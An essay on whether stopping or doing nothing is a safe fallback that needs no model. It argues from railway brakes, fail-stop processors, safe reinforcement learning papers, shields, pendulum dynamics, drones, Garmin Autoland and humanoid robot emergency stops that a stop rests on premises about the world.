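# Whether stopping or doing nothing is a safe fallback that needs no model

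## Why stopping is the usual fallback

A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer rely on its normal way of choosing actions. Trains, factory machines, computers and robots all need one, and designers commonly choose some form of stopping, such as braking the train, cutting power to the machine or halting the processor. Many engineers and AI researchers also treat stopping, or doing nothing, as the one response that needs no model of the world, since a robot that cannot predict what its actions will do can still stop acting. This is close to true for some machines, but not for others, such as an aircraft in flight.

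The assumption is important in safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards actions that lead to higher rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that apply even during learning, because trial and error can cause harm, such as a fall down a staircase.

### A guarantee and the model under it

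Take a cleaning robot that is learning efficient routes across a floor with a descending staircase at one end. Ten times a second it picks a new command. Let *d* be its distance from the top step and *u* the distance towards the step that it tells its wheels to cover before the next command. Wheels slip and overrun, so the robot actually covers *s* × *u*. Its engineers have measured *s* on this floor and never found it outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. Writing *d′* for the distance that remains after the move, they get

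*d′* = *d* − *s* × *u*, with *s* between 0.8 and 1.2.

This is a dynamics model, a description of how the system and its surroundings change over time, with and without the controller's actions. The engineers put a filter between the learning algorithm and the wheels. It passes a command if 1.2 × *u* is at most *d* and shortens it otherwise. At 3.3 cm from the edge, a command of 3 cm could carry the robot 3.6 cm, so the filter shortens it. The filter passes a command of 2.5 cm, which could carry the robot at most 3 cm. If the robot starts on the floor, it is still on the floor after one step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. This guarantee is attractive because it holds however badly the algorithm has learned.

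Working methods are more elaborate. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) surveys monitors that override unsafe actions, schemes that switch to a backup policy when they cannot certify that the system would recover from the learned action, and filters that solve a small planning problem for every proposed input. For the cleaning robot, and for these methods wherever they predict what an action will do, the guarantee is only that if the model is right, the bad event will not happen.

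Now suppose somebody mops the floor. The robot commands 2 cm and its sensors register 2.9 cm, so *s* is 1.45. This observation invalidates the model, meaning it shows during operation that the model is wrong, and guarantees that rest on the model no longer hold. Nothing bad has necessarily happened yet, and the robot may be a metre from the stairs. But at 2.5 cm from the edge, the filter would still pass a 2 cm command and the robot would go over. Replacing 1.2 with 1.45 does not fix this, because one measurement on a wet floor does not limit how large *s* could be in the next.

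When a robot's model fails, its motors will still respond a tenth of a second later, even if only to the absence of a command. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the robot will do, and the usual choice is to stop.

### From railway brakes to fail-stop processors

Engineers made stopping the fallback long before robotics. In early air brakes on trains, a compressor pushed air along a pipe and the pressure applied the brakes, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse reversed this. According to *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, a brochure from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, his patent of 5 March 1872 gave each car its own reservoir of compressed air. Any loss of pressure in the pipe applied the brakes, so the whole train would stop if air escaped or cars separated.

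Some British railway companies resisted self-acting brakes. In an 1879 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, Mr Baxter, the member for Montrose, cited 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876 that were serious enough for an official inquiry. Officials thought efficient brakes might have prevented or mitigated 952 of them. The chairman of the London and North Western Railway had nevertheless told a company meeting that its directors "set their faces against self-acting brakes". Some of the resistance was about cost, but Mr Tennant, a railway director, had a better objection. He opposed the demand that a brake apply itself instantly in case of accident, because an axle or a wheel can break without affecting the brake mechanism. He was right that a self-acting brake reacts only to a loss of air. Another speaker quoted a letter from an engineer on the Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, who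 recalled that drivers and guards had only been guessing at their trains' stopping distances. In the commission's trials, express trains travelling at 45 miles an hour or a little more needed 800 to 1,200 yards to stop.

Ten years later the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the Board of Trade order continuous brakes on passenger trains, and required that such a brake be "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". The law thus prescribed stopping as the response to a broken control link. Yet Peacock (1968), in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, a British Rail research report, remarked that railway brakes had traditionally contained a large element of "fail-safe" and that nobody had ever defined this quality precisely.

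Emergency-stop buttons on factory machines commonly follow Westinghouse's principle. The button sits in a circuit that must stay closed for the machine to run, so pressing the button or cutting its wire stops the machine.

In computing, *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defined this habit as a property of a processor, which halts in response to any internal failure before the effects become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) explained the appeal. A failing processor may behave arbitrarily, and other processors may act on its false outputs, with possibly disastrous results. Halting prevents this because a halted processor produces no false outputs.

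But Schneider also saw that halting is not enough where a system has to deliver its outputs on time. When his fail-stop processor halts, other processors can detect this and read the part of its storage that survives, so that they can carry on its work. Halting this way requires extra hardware. To cover a single failure, his design runs the same program on two processors and keeps copies of the storage on three. The storage processes compare what the two copies of the program try to write, and trigger a halt when the requests disagree. Even this only approximates the ideal, because with finite hardware, enough failures can disable the mechanism that detects errors.

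### The assumption in recent designs

Later writers on autonomous machines have kept the idea of stopping but often left out the successor. In their templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call for an "eyes closed" strategy for a vehicle whose sensors have all failed, and give slowing down and stopping as a simple example. They also list halting as a recovery action, by which they mean temporarily entering a safe state that the designers defined beforehand. In a safe state, the risk is acceptable and stays so for as long as the system must remain there. Stopping itself only ends activity or motion. It often leaves the system in a safe state, so it is easy to write as if it always did.

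Zhong and colleagues, who work at a Chinese industrial control company, are more explicit than most about what their stop rests on. In their design a learned model ranks candidate actions, and a separate shield strikes out every candidate that fails one of eight fixed checks, for collision, joint limits, slope and so on. Sometimes no candidate survives. The robot then works down a ladder of fallbacks:

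- stop, using a certified braking manoeuvre
- reverse to the most recent state in which some candidate passed
- search again among a larger set of candidates
- call a human operator

Engineers verify the braking manoeuvre offline for every state in which the robot may operate, and the paper describes it as "always available under Assumption 1". Assumption 1 is that the shield's geometric and kinematic model is conservative relative to the real robot, and that its map of free space meets the reliability in the sensor's specification. One of the eight checks rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake in time.

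The stop on the first rung does use a model, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Whether the stop is reliable depends on why the robot needs it. If the candidates were merely poor, the model is sound and so is the stop. But if the robot has picked up a load that lengthens its stopping distance, the model is wrong about both the candidates and the stop. The paper lists this case among the hazards its guarantee does not cover.

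Its experiments also do not test a robot carrying a load that its specification omits. The nine configurations compared differ in how the controller picks its actions. Over 600 simulated episodes per configuration, collisions fell from 18% with the unprotected policy to 3% with the full system, which is a good result for the architecture as a whole.

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that steps down from normal driving through a series of reduced modes as its components fail. In Emergency Stop mode, the remaining controller lacks the information for anything more advanced and sends braking commands "to blindly stop the vehicle as quickly as possible". The paper then assumes, in a single sentence, that the vehicle is immediately in a safe state. It makes the same assumption for Safe Stop, a mode in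 which the car pulls over quickly or, if necessary, stops in its lane.

"Immediately" seems too strong a word, since the car is still moving when the mode begins. Apart from this assumption, the verification was exacting. Fu and colleagues described each component as a state machine and had software check the combined system exhaustively, covering over 1 billion states and 10 billion transitions in the final version. The method found real faults, including a deadlock in an earlier version, where fault reports filled the network and blocked the command to change modes. This deadlock had not shown up when the model used smaller message buffers.

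Their five safety requirements, however, concern the switching logic and don't mention speed, the road or other traffic: the system never deadlocks, exactly one working component controls the vehicle, and the system switches to the right mode when necessary. The proof therefore establishes that the modelled car enters Emergency Stop when it should. Fu and colleagues assume that Emergency Stop itself is safe. To keep the model small enough to check, they also assume that monitors catch every fault and that mode changes take no time, among other simplifications, and they acknowledge a gap between any formal model and the system that engineers eventually build. This is a reasonable way to verify switching logic, but the result is not evidence that blind braking is safe.

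### What stopping has in its favour

The most important advantage of stopping is that braking removes a machine's kinetic energy. The harm a moving machine can do is proportional to that energy, which grows with the square of its speed. In the 1879 debate, Arthur Peel described an accident in which a train crew had 1,500 yards' warning of a gap in the track. The train slowed from 40 miles an hour to 6 before it went into the gap, losing about 98% of its kinetic energy, even though the four men working the brakes had applied them at four different times. Braking that is too late to prevent a collision, or badly carried out, can still make the collision much less severe.

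Stopping also gives people time to find out why the robot's model failed, which is far easier when the robot is standing still. The last step in Zhong and colleagues' ladder is to ask for a human operator, who would rather take over a stationary robot than one in the middle of a manoeuvre.

Stopping is also easier to test than a learned policy, which can produce an enormous variety of behaviour, because a stop is one manoeuvre that engineers can try at every speed and load they expect. Zhong and colleagues move their system to a new robot by supplying the robot's specification and verifying its braking again, without retraining the learned model. The simplest channel in Fu and colleagues' car uses no sensors, so it remains usable after the sensors fail. Bloomfield and colleagues build their recovery functions from conventional software because engineers can use established methods to show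 that such software does what it should.

The obvious drawback of stopping is that the machine does no work. A controller that always stopped would look excellent if judged on collisions alone, so Zhong and colleagues report how often their robot uses its fallbacks. For many machines, though, the lost work is acceptable, and designers can see and measure it.

The cleaning robot is close to the best case for stopping. With *u* = 0, its equation gives *d′* = *d* whatever the value of *s*, so stopping does not require knowing *s*, which the wet floor made unknown. The robot is light and slow enough to come to rest almost at once, nothing else depends on its next move, and its owner can pick it up an hour later. It reaches a safe state even though its guarantee relied on a value of *s* that turned out to be wrong. Stopping still relies on the rest of the equation, in particular the claim that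 a robot with no command stays where it is, which is true on a level floor but may not be on a ramp.

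## What "needs no model" can mean

The cleaning robot's stop did not depend on *s*, but it did assume that a robot with no command stays where it is. Someone who says that such a stop needs no model could mean that the robot predicts nothing at the moment it stops. They could mean, as reinforcement learning researchers do, that the robot learned from experience how good stopping is without learning what stopping leads to. Or they could mean that the stop is safe whatever the world is like. This last claim is false, and it is the only one of the three that would make stopping a reliable fallback in every unexpected situation.

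An emergency-stop button needs no prediction, since pressing it cuts the power whether or not that is a good idea. This is an advantage because the button cannot miscalculate, and it still works when the machine's software has crashed. But deciding whether a machine should have the button takes a model, which is part of the manufacturer's risk assessment and can be wrong. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, requires an emergency stop but exempts machines on which it "would not lessen the risk", either because it would not stop the machine any sooner or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the risk. To tell whether the exemption applies, a manufacturer has to know how the machine behaves during and after a stop. Where necessary, the device must also trigger safeguarding movements, so on some machines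 pressing the button starts a movement.

Reinforcement learning uses "model-free" more narrowly. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, describe model-free algorithms as ones that directly update a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, or a value function, which gives the reward to expect from each state. Q-learning, for example, keeps a number *Q*(*x*, *a*) for every state *x* and action *a*, as an estimate of the total reward to come. When action *a* brings reward *r* and leads to state *x′*, the algorithm updates the number:

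new *Q*(*x*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*x*, *a*) + *α* × (*r* + the highest *Q* in *x′*)

Here *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The algorithm never stores where *a* leads. Jin and colleagues add a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and prove that the algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps.

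Their proof does make assumptions about the world: experience comes in episodes of fixed length, the same rules govern every episode, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. A mistake can therefore lose at most one episode's reward. A Q-learner has to stop to find out that stopping is harmful. It learns about the null action, the action that counts as doing nothing, from the conditions in which it has already tried it, so it can't tell whether that action is safe on a ramp it has never been on.

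"Model-free" in this sense also describes how an algorithm learns, and what it learns may still contain a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their method gives the agent a choice between two goals and takes its choice as a sign of which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices give an estimate of the probability that an action leads to a given state. By their formula, if an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, a true probability of 50% can be estimated to within 10 percentage points. Nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results. The proof also assumes that the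 agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments where a mistake can be fatal.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the cleaning robot is crossing a doorway when its forward sensors fail. In one world, a fire door is coming down and will crush the robot if it stops. In another, workers have taken up the floor beyond the doorway, and the robot will fall if it continues. Everything it has sensed so far is the same in both worlds. Its choice can depend only on what it has sensed and perhaps on chance, so it stops with the same probability *p* in both. It is destroyed with probability *p* in the world with the door and 1 − *p* in the world with the hole. These add up to 1, so the larger of them is at least one half:

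max(*p*, 1 − *p*) ≥ 1/2

A robot that always stops has *p* = 1 and is certain to be crushed in the world with the door. No policy can guarantee better than the one-half chance of survival that a coin toss gives. Faster computers and better learning algorithms don't improve on this, because the robot has no evidence and can't survive a mistake to learn from it. More options don't necessarily help either. If there are *n* actions and *n* possible worlds, and a different action is the only safe one in each world, the worst-case probability of failure is at least 1 − 1/*n*. Reversing might be safe in both of the doorway's worlds, but relying on that means assuming something about those worlds.

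Falling fire doors are rare, so stopping can easily be the right choice. If the world with the door has probability *q* and the world with the hole has probability 1 − *q*, then stopping fails with probability *q* and continuing fails with probability 1 − *q*, so the robot should stop whenever *q* is below one half. But the estimate of *q* comes from experience with doors and floors, so a decision to stop because *q* is small depends on that experience.

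Researchers in safe exploration, the study of how an agent can learn without ruinous mistakes, have known about this problem for some time. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes a version in which an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both. Kosoy calls the bad state a trap. Once the agent is in it, its shortfall against the best policy for that environment, called regret, grows in proportion to time. Kosoy writes that the problem "clearly cannot be overcome without using prior knowledge about the environment".

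An agent could assume nothing and learn from experience. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) examines agents that are guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run across a wide class of environments. To do this, they have to keep trying everything. Under a mild condition (roughly, that the agent never reaches a point where near-maximal reward is assured forever), every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. These events include the agent's own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to bring about even that, which the paper calls being incapacitated.

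In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) group approaches to the problem of irreversible errors by what they assume: that the agent can recover from every error, that it starts with enough knowledge to avoid the fatal ones, or that it can get outside help. They take the third approach, with an agent that consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations, and prove that it can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Kosoy's agent similarly hands decisions to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

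In both models, help arrives within the same time step, so the agent never has to wait. A real robot has to do something while it waits for help. Designers usually have it stop, which only works if stopping is safe.

Prior knowledge can take the form of known safe places, as in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), where a simulated rover starts from such places and cautiously works outwards. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a cautious policy, which takes over when the learned model is too uncertain to show that an action is safe. The paper assumes that, from any state, this policy incurs no more expected cost than the optimal safe policy, and separately considers what happens when that assumption is false.

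The assumption that doing nothing is safe is plainest in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025). In each round, an agent either commits to a task policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, or abstains, for a reward of exactly 0. It can trust the policy in familiar situations, and similar situations bring similar rewards. The paper then considers *T* rounds in which every situation is very unfamiliar, at distance *T* from the familiar case. Committing might always earn 1, or it might earn 1 − *L* × *T*, where *L* limits how fast rewards can change with distance. The agent cannot tell which without trying. If it never commits, it may miss out on *T*, and if it commits even once, it may lose *L* × *T* − 1. Either way, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to *T*.

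This resembles the doorway without the falling fire door, because Liaw and Plaut stipulate that abstaining is always safe. They state this assumption explicitly and cite six other papers that also assume a safe fallback action. The assumption is a sensible way to isolate the question of when to act, but it means that their results cannot support the claim that inaction is safe.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls a way of exploring safe if, whenever somebody recalls the robot, it can get back to its starting point with at least some chosen probability. This definition gives inaction no special status. The probability is computed from a belief, which is a set of possible dynamics with a weight on each. In one example, two equally likely worlds have different routes home, and the robot does not know which route it needs. The paper counts the trip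 as unsafe, even though a route exists in both worlds, because it requires a single way of returning that meets the chosen probability across the whole belief. The method therefore needs a belief to start from, and its guarantee is only as good as that belief.

### The five premises behind a stop

Since a stop cannot be safe in every possible world, the argument for it must rest on premises about this one. Written out, there are five:

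1. The controller can command the stop.
2. The command brings the system to rest.
3. The system comes to rest before it does harm.
4. Being at rest is safe in the place where it happens.
5. It stays safe until help arrives.

Whether the controller can command a stop depends mostly on the machine's own wiring and software. Engineers can test this in a workshop by deliberately cutting cables and crashing computers. The European Union regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once the command has been given.

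Whether the command brings a machine to rest depends on the physics of the machine and whatever holds it up. A robot on a level floor comes to rest without power, while an aircraft in flight does not. Even a factory machine can move after a stop. The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent any drift from the stopping position or ensure it poses no risk. It also requires that moving parts and held workpieces not fall.

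The timing premise depends on both the machine and its surroundings. A stop that takes two seconds is fast enough if the nearest person is ten seconds away. The regulation requires a guard that stays locked until the danger has passed if somebody could reach the machine's moving parts before then. The manufacturer therefore needs to know both how long the machine takes to stop moving and how quickly a person can reach it. Sometimes the operator can make this premise true in advance. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who keeps it low enough to land safely if it is shut down, whereas a shutdown higher up would wreck it.

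Judging whether a machine is safe at rest in a particular place requires knowing what is there and what depends on the machine. The cleaning robot is safe at rest in the middle of a room but not under a closing fire door, even though the robot itself is the same in both places. But knowledge of the surroundings comes from the sensors and maps whose failure may have prompted the stop.

The last premise is a forecast, partly about people. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets its agents use emergency stops, after which a human steps in, and lists this as one of its major limitations. Human intervention is often expensive, for instance when the agent is somewhere hazardous or remote. The forecast may also depend on power. The European Union regulation lets some circuits stay live after isolation to hold parts in place, and a machine that depends on such a circuit is safe only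 while the supply lasts. If a stop leaves the drives powered, the machine has to monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has a 98% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 90%. Fu and colleagues' assumption that a blindly braking car is immediately in a safe state includes every premise except that the controller can send the command. The premises about the machine are generally the easiest to test, while those about its surroundings are most likely to be in doubt when a robot can no longer assess its situation.

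### Why weaker assumptions are enough

A defender of stopping can accept all of this. Few engineers believe that a stop works in every conceivable world. When they say it needs no model, they probably mean that it needs fewer and weaker assumptions than normal operation. I think this is the best reply, and in many cases it is correct.

Here, one assumption is "weaker" than another if it holds in every world where the other holds and in at least one more. The cleaning robot's filter works only if *s* stays within its measured range and a robot with no command stays still. The stop needs only the second condition, so it works in every world where the filter works, and also on the mopped floor, where the filter fails. Having "fewer" assumptions matters much less, since anyone can turn five assumptions into one by joining them with "and".

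Sometimes neither assumption is weaker. In the doorway, continuing is safe only in the world with the door, and stopping is safe only in the world with the hole. To choose between them, the designer has to judge which world is more likely. The same can happen to the cleaning robot on a ramp. If its motors hold it in place during normal operation and it rolls when they lose power, normal operation works on slopes where the stop fails.

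Designers can also build a system so that stopping requires no assumptions beyond those of normal operation. Zhong and colleagues do this by allowing an action only if the robot could still brake in time. But if stopping and normal operation depend on the same assumption about braking, one surprise, such as their robot's unlisted load, can make both fail. A fallback is useful after a model fails only if its assumptions are strictly weaker than the model's and still hold.

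Some methods apply this idea to every action. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps a set of candidate models and permits an action only if it is safe under all of them. It drops a model when observations contradict it. The proof assumes that one of the candidates is accurate, which is a weaker assumption when the set is larger. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) keeps a system safe for a whole set of possible dynamics, and the region in which the system may operate can grow as data shrink the set. Checking safety against the average of the candidates is not a substitute, because Moldovan and Abbeel construct a case in which a policy is unsafe given two equally likely models but looks safe under their average.

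Under a weaker assumption, fewer actions qualify. With enough candidate models, stopping may be the only action left, and if the candidates include both of the doorway's worlds, not even stopping qualifies. If observations eliminated every candidate, however, every action would count as "safe according to all remaining models", because no model would be left to rule any out. The proof excludes this case by assuming that one candidate is accurate, but in an actual robot this is the case for which the designer needs a fallback.

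The claim that a stop needs weaker assumptions is defensible because it identifies specific conditions, such as a wet floor, in which the normal guarantee fails and the stop still works, and engineers can test them. The claim that a stop needs no model specifies no such conditions, and the doorway is a counterexample to it. If a stop needs only weaker assumptions, it also matters which part of a model has failed. The cleaning robot's slip on the wet floor contradicted the range for *s* but not the stop's assumption. If the robot had instead moved 3 cm while sending no command, that would have contradicted the only assumption the stop relied on, and cutting the command again would have left the robot rolling.

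## Sending no command: aircraft, balancing robots and spacecraft

A robot that rolls without a command is following its drift, the change a system undergoes when the controller sends a zero command. Control engineers commonly write the motion of a machine as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) × *u*

Here *x* is the state, such as the machine's position and speed, and *u* is the command. The factor *g*(*x*) sets how strongly the command acts in that state. The drift *f*(*x*) covers gravity, friction and anything else that changes the state regardless of the command. With *u* = 0 only *f*(*x*) is left, so the machine stays in the same state only where *f*(*x*) = 0. Engineers call such a state an equilibrium.

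Put the cleaning robot on a ramp that rises 1 m for every 12 m of floor. Let *v* be its speed down the ramp and *u* the acceleration that its motors add in the same direction. Gravity adds about 0.8 metres per second every second, so without friction

d*v*/d*t* = 0.8 + *u*

With *u* = 0, a robot that starts at rest on the ramp rolls 40 cm in the first second and 1.6 m in the first two. It can stand still there only if *u* = −0.8. On a level floor the 0.8 term disappears, so the robot can stand still without a command.

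An equilibrium also has to be stable, because no machine sits on it exactly. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at a stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a nudge. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is at an unstable equilibrium, because any nudge sends it further away. The robot on the level floor is between these two cases, because after a push it stays in its new place.

### Four kinds of nothing

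"Doing nothing" can mean at least four different instructions to a motor. Suppose the cleaning robot is climbing the ramp at a steady speed when its planning software crashes.

- A zero command sets the motors' push to zero. The robot slows down, stops and rolls back.
- Holding the last command keeps the motors pushing as before. The robot climbs on at the same speed, and when it reaches level floor at the top, the same push makes it accelerate.
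- Commanding zero velocity gives a target to a smaller control loop, which measures the wheels' speed and pushes against any movement. The robot stops and stands still, and nobody has to tell it how steep the ramp is.
- Cutting the power leaves everything to the mechanics. If springs clamp a brake onto the wheels when the current fails, the robot stands still. Otherwise it rolls back.

Commanding zero velocity looks best here, but it needs power, a working motor and a correct speed reading. On a wet ramp, the robot can slide while its wheels stand still, so the control loop has no error to correct.

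Neither sending zero nor holding the last command is better in general. A boat in a long river bend keeps following the bend if its rudder stays where it was, but runs into the bank if the rudder returns to the centre. Just after a sharp turn around a floating log, centring the rudder is better. A designer who picks one in advance is predicting which situation will be more common when commands stop arriving.

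### A pole that falls

An inverted pendulum is a weight on top of a rod that can tip about its base. Take a light rod 1 m long and let *θ* be its lean from the vertical. Gravity accelerates the lean at a rate of 9.81 × sin *θ*, and for small angles, measured in radians, sin *θ* is almost equal to *θ*:

d²*θ*/d*t*² = 9.81 × *θ*

The upright position is an equilibrium, because the right-hand side is zero when *θ* is. If somebody releases the pendulum at rest with a small lean *θ*₀, the lean after *t* seconds is

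*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ × cosh(3.13 × *t*)

where 3.13 is the square root of 9.81. The function cosh (the hyperbolic cosine) starts at 1 and soon grows almost exponentially. A lean of 1 degree becomes 2.5 degrees after half a second and about 11 degrees after one second. Greater care at the start gains little time. A pendulum released with a tenth of a degree of lean reaches the same 11 degrees only about 0.7 seconds later.

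If the same pendulum hangs down, the sign of the right-hand side changes and the solution becomes a cosine. The pendulum swings up to 1 degree to either side until friction stops it. Sending no command is a good fallback for the hanging pendulum and a bad one for the upright one, though both start 1 degree from an equilibrium.

To hold the pendulum up, a controller can measure the lean and push back in proportion to it. If the push adds an angular acceleration of −*k* × *θ*, the equation becomes

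d²*θ*/d*t*² = (9.81 − *k*) × *θ*

Any *k* above 9.81 makes the pendulum swing instead of fall, and a second push that opposes the tipping speed makes the swing die away. The controller does not need to know the exact length, because *k* = 30 balances any such pendulum longer than about 33 cm if the controller reacts quickly enough. But if it pushes in the wrong direction, the pendulum falls faster than it would with no controller. Balancing therefore needs a model that has the right direction for the push but only a rough strength.

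### Backup policies that rest and backup policies that balance

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, builds a fallback for both kinds of machine. His method pairs a learned policy with a backup policy. Before each action, it simulates one step of the learned policy followed by up to *N* steps of the backup policy. If the backup policy gets the robot to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, without passing through an unsafe state, the robot takes the learned action. Otherwise it takes the backup action.

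In the proof, the robot starts in a state from which the backup works. A learned action passes the test only if it leads to another such state, and a backup action continues a recovery that already works. So the robot never enters a state from which the backup would fail.

The backup is meant to bring the robot to what Bastani calls a safe equilibrium point, a safe state together with a command that keeps the robot in it. The command need not be zero. His examples include a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering and a swimming robot treading water. The robot is at rest in each example, but its motors may have to work hard to keep it there.

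A car's backup can be to slam on the brakes and stay stopped. A robot balanced at an unstable equilibrium needs continued feedback, because a tiny disturbance would tip it over. Bastani uses a linear quadratic regulator, a standard form of feedback that pushes back in proportion to each deviation. He also computes how far from the equilibrium the feedback can be trusted. To do so, he looks for a quantity *V* that never increases while the feedback is running, so a robot that starts in the region where *V* is below some level never leaves it. The backup only has to bring the robot into this region, not exactly to the equilibrium.

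Bastani tested the method in simulation on a cart that has to move right without letting its pole lean more than 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees). With zero command, a 1 m pendulum that starts at rest with a lean of 1 degree passes that limit in 0.9 seconds. The command in this task is the cart's acceleration, so with zero command the cart would keep its present speed instead of stopping.

He trained the learned policy on runs of 200 steps. At that length it was perfectly safe without the shield and travelled further than the shielded version. On runs of 1,000 steps it was almost never safe, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. A third version, which could balance the pole but had no policy for recovering from larger leans, was also safe in both tests. It hardly moved, because it could not leave the region where balancing alone was enough.

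The longer runs changed the demands on the learned policy but not the physics. They are good evidence that the shield protects against a policy used outside its training, but the method assumes that the dynamics are known and free of randomness and that the robot sees obstacles correctly. It uses the same equations to simulate the backup, set the feedback and compute the region where the feedback works. If observations show that these equations are wrong, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. Bastani leaves unknown dynamics to later work, and a sequel, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), addresses randomness.

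### Aircraft and drones

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Its wings produce lift only while air flows over them, so it has to keep moving, and it burns fuel to hold a constant speed and height. If the engine stops, the aircraft can no longer stay level and has to glide. An aircraft that moves 10 m forward for every metre of height it loses will travel about 30 km from a height of 3,000 m before it reaches the ground.

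The aircraft can rest safely only on the ground, and landing takes more knowledge than cruising. In many situations it can fly on for an hour but could not land in the next five minutes. The cleaning robot's case was the reverse, since stopping worked in every world where normal operation worked and in some others.

A quadcopter can stop in mid-air only if its rotors lift exactly its weight. At zero thrust, it falls about 5 m in the first second and 20 m in the first two. Losing the radio link is different because it removes only the pilot's commands. The onboard flight controller keeps driving the rotors and follows a lost-link procedure chosen before take-off, commonly to hover, land on the spot or fly back to the starting point.

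A drone's fallback procedures each depend on different conditions. Hovering needs a position fix or a camera to hold the drone in place against the wind, and it can last only until the battery runs out. Landing on the spot is safe only if there is no lake, road or crowd below. Flying back needs a satellite position, enough charge to cover the distance against the wind, and a height that clears every tree and mast on the way. A return that works well over farmland could fly the drone into a crane in a city, so the operator has to know the site when choosing the procedure.

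Some crewed aircraft now have an automatic fallback too, called Autoland and made by the avionics company Garmin. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) describes it as the first certified autonomous system designed to take control in an emergency and land an aircraft without human help. It was first certified in May 2020. It can activate by itself, and anyone aboard can start it with a button. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the version for the PC-12 PRO can select an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land after the pilot becomes incapacitated.

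Autoland's first recorded use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to the operator's chief executive, cited in BNT's Bulgarian news report *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, Autoland activated automatically, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks and decided to leave it on. By the same account, the system chose a landing site by distance and runway length, notified the tower of an emergency landing in 19 minutes, and landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that the operator also said the pilots were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned.

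Choosing a site this way requires the aircraft's position and a database of airports. To land, the system also needs the aircraft's speed and its height above the runway, and must predict how the aircraft will respond to its controls in the current wind. The person who presses the button doesn't need to know how to fly, because Garmin's engineers built that knowledge into the system.

One landing with two conscious pilots on standby is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have a one-in-two chance of succeeding on its first use. The certification testing has to provide much stronger evidence. Autoland is also a fallback for one particular failure, the loss of the pilot, which doesn't affect any of the system's assumptions about the aircraft. Damage to a wing would be harder to handle, because the aircraft might no longer respond as the system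 predicts.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

Like an aircraft, a humanoid robot can fall if it receives no commands, though only from a height of one or two metres. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. In early findings reported by MIT Technology Review, a study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE named physical stability, the ability to avoid toppling over, as the main safety problem.

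The usual emergency stop makes this problem worse if it cuts power immediately. In a category 1 stop, by contrast, the actuators keep power until the machine has stopped, according to safety slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2021).

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that by the third generation of its humanoid robot, Digit, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. If Digit lost communication with this controller, it responded in a way that would have been sensible for a factory arm but made the humanoid fall over, "creating new risks not previously accounted for".

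The company later moved the safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also works when communication fails. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that after somebody presses the switch, the actuators stay powered until the robot can stop gently without falling.

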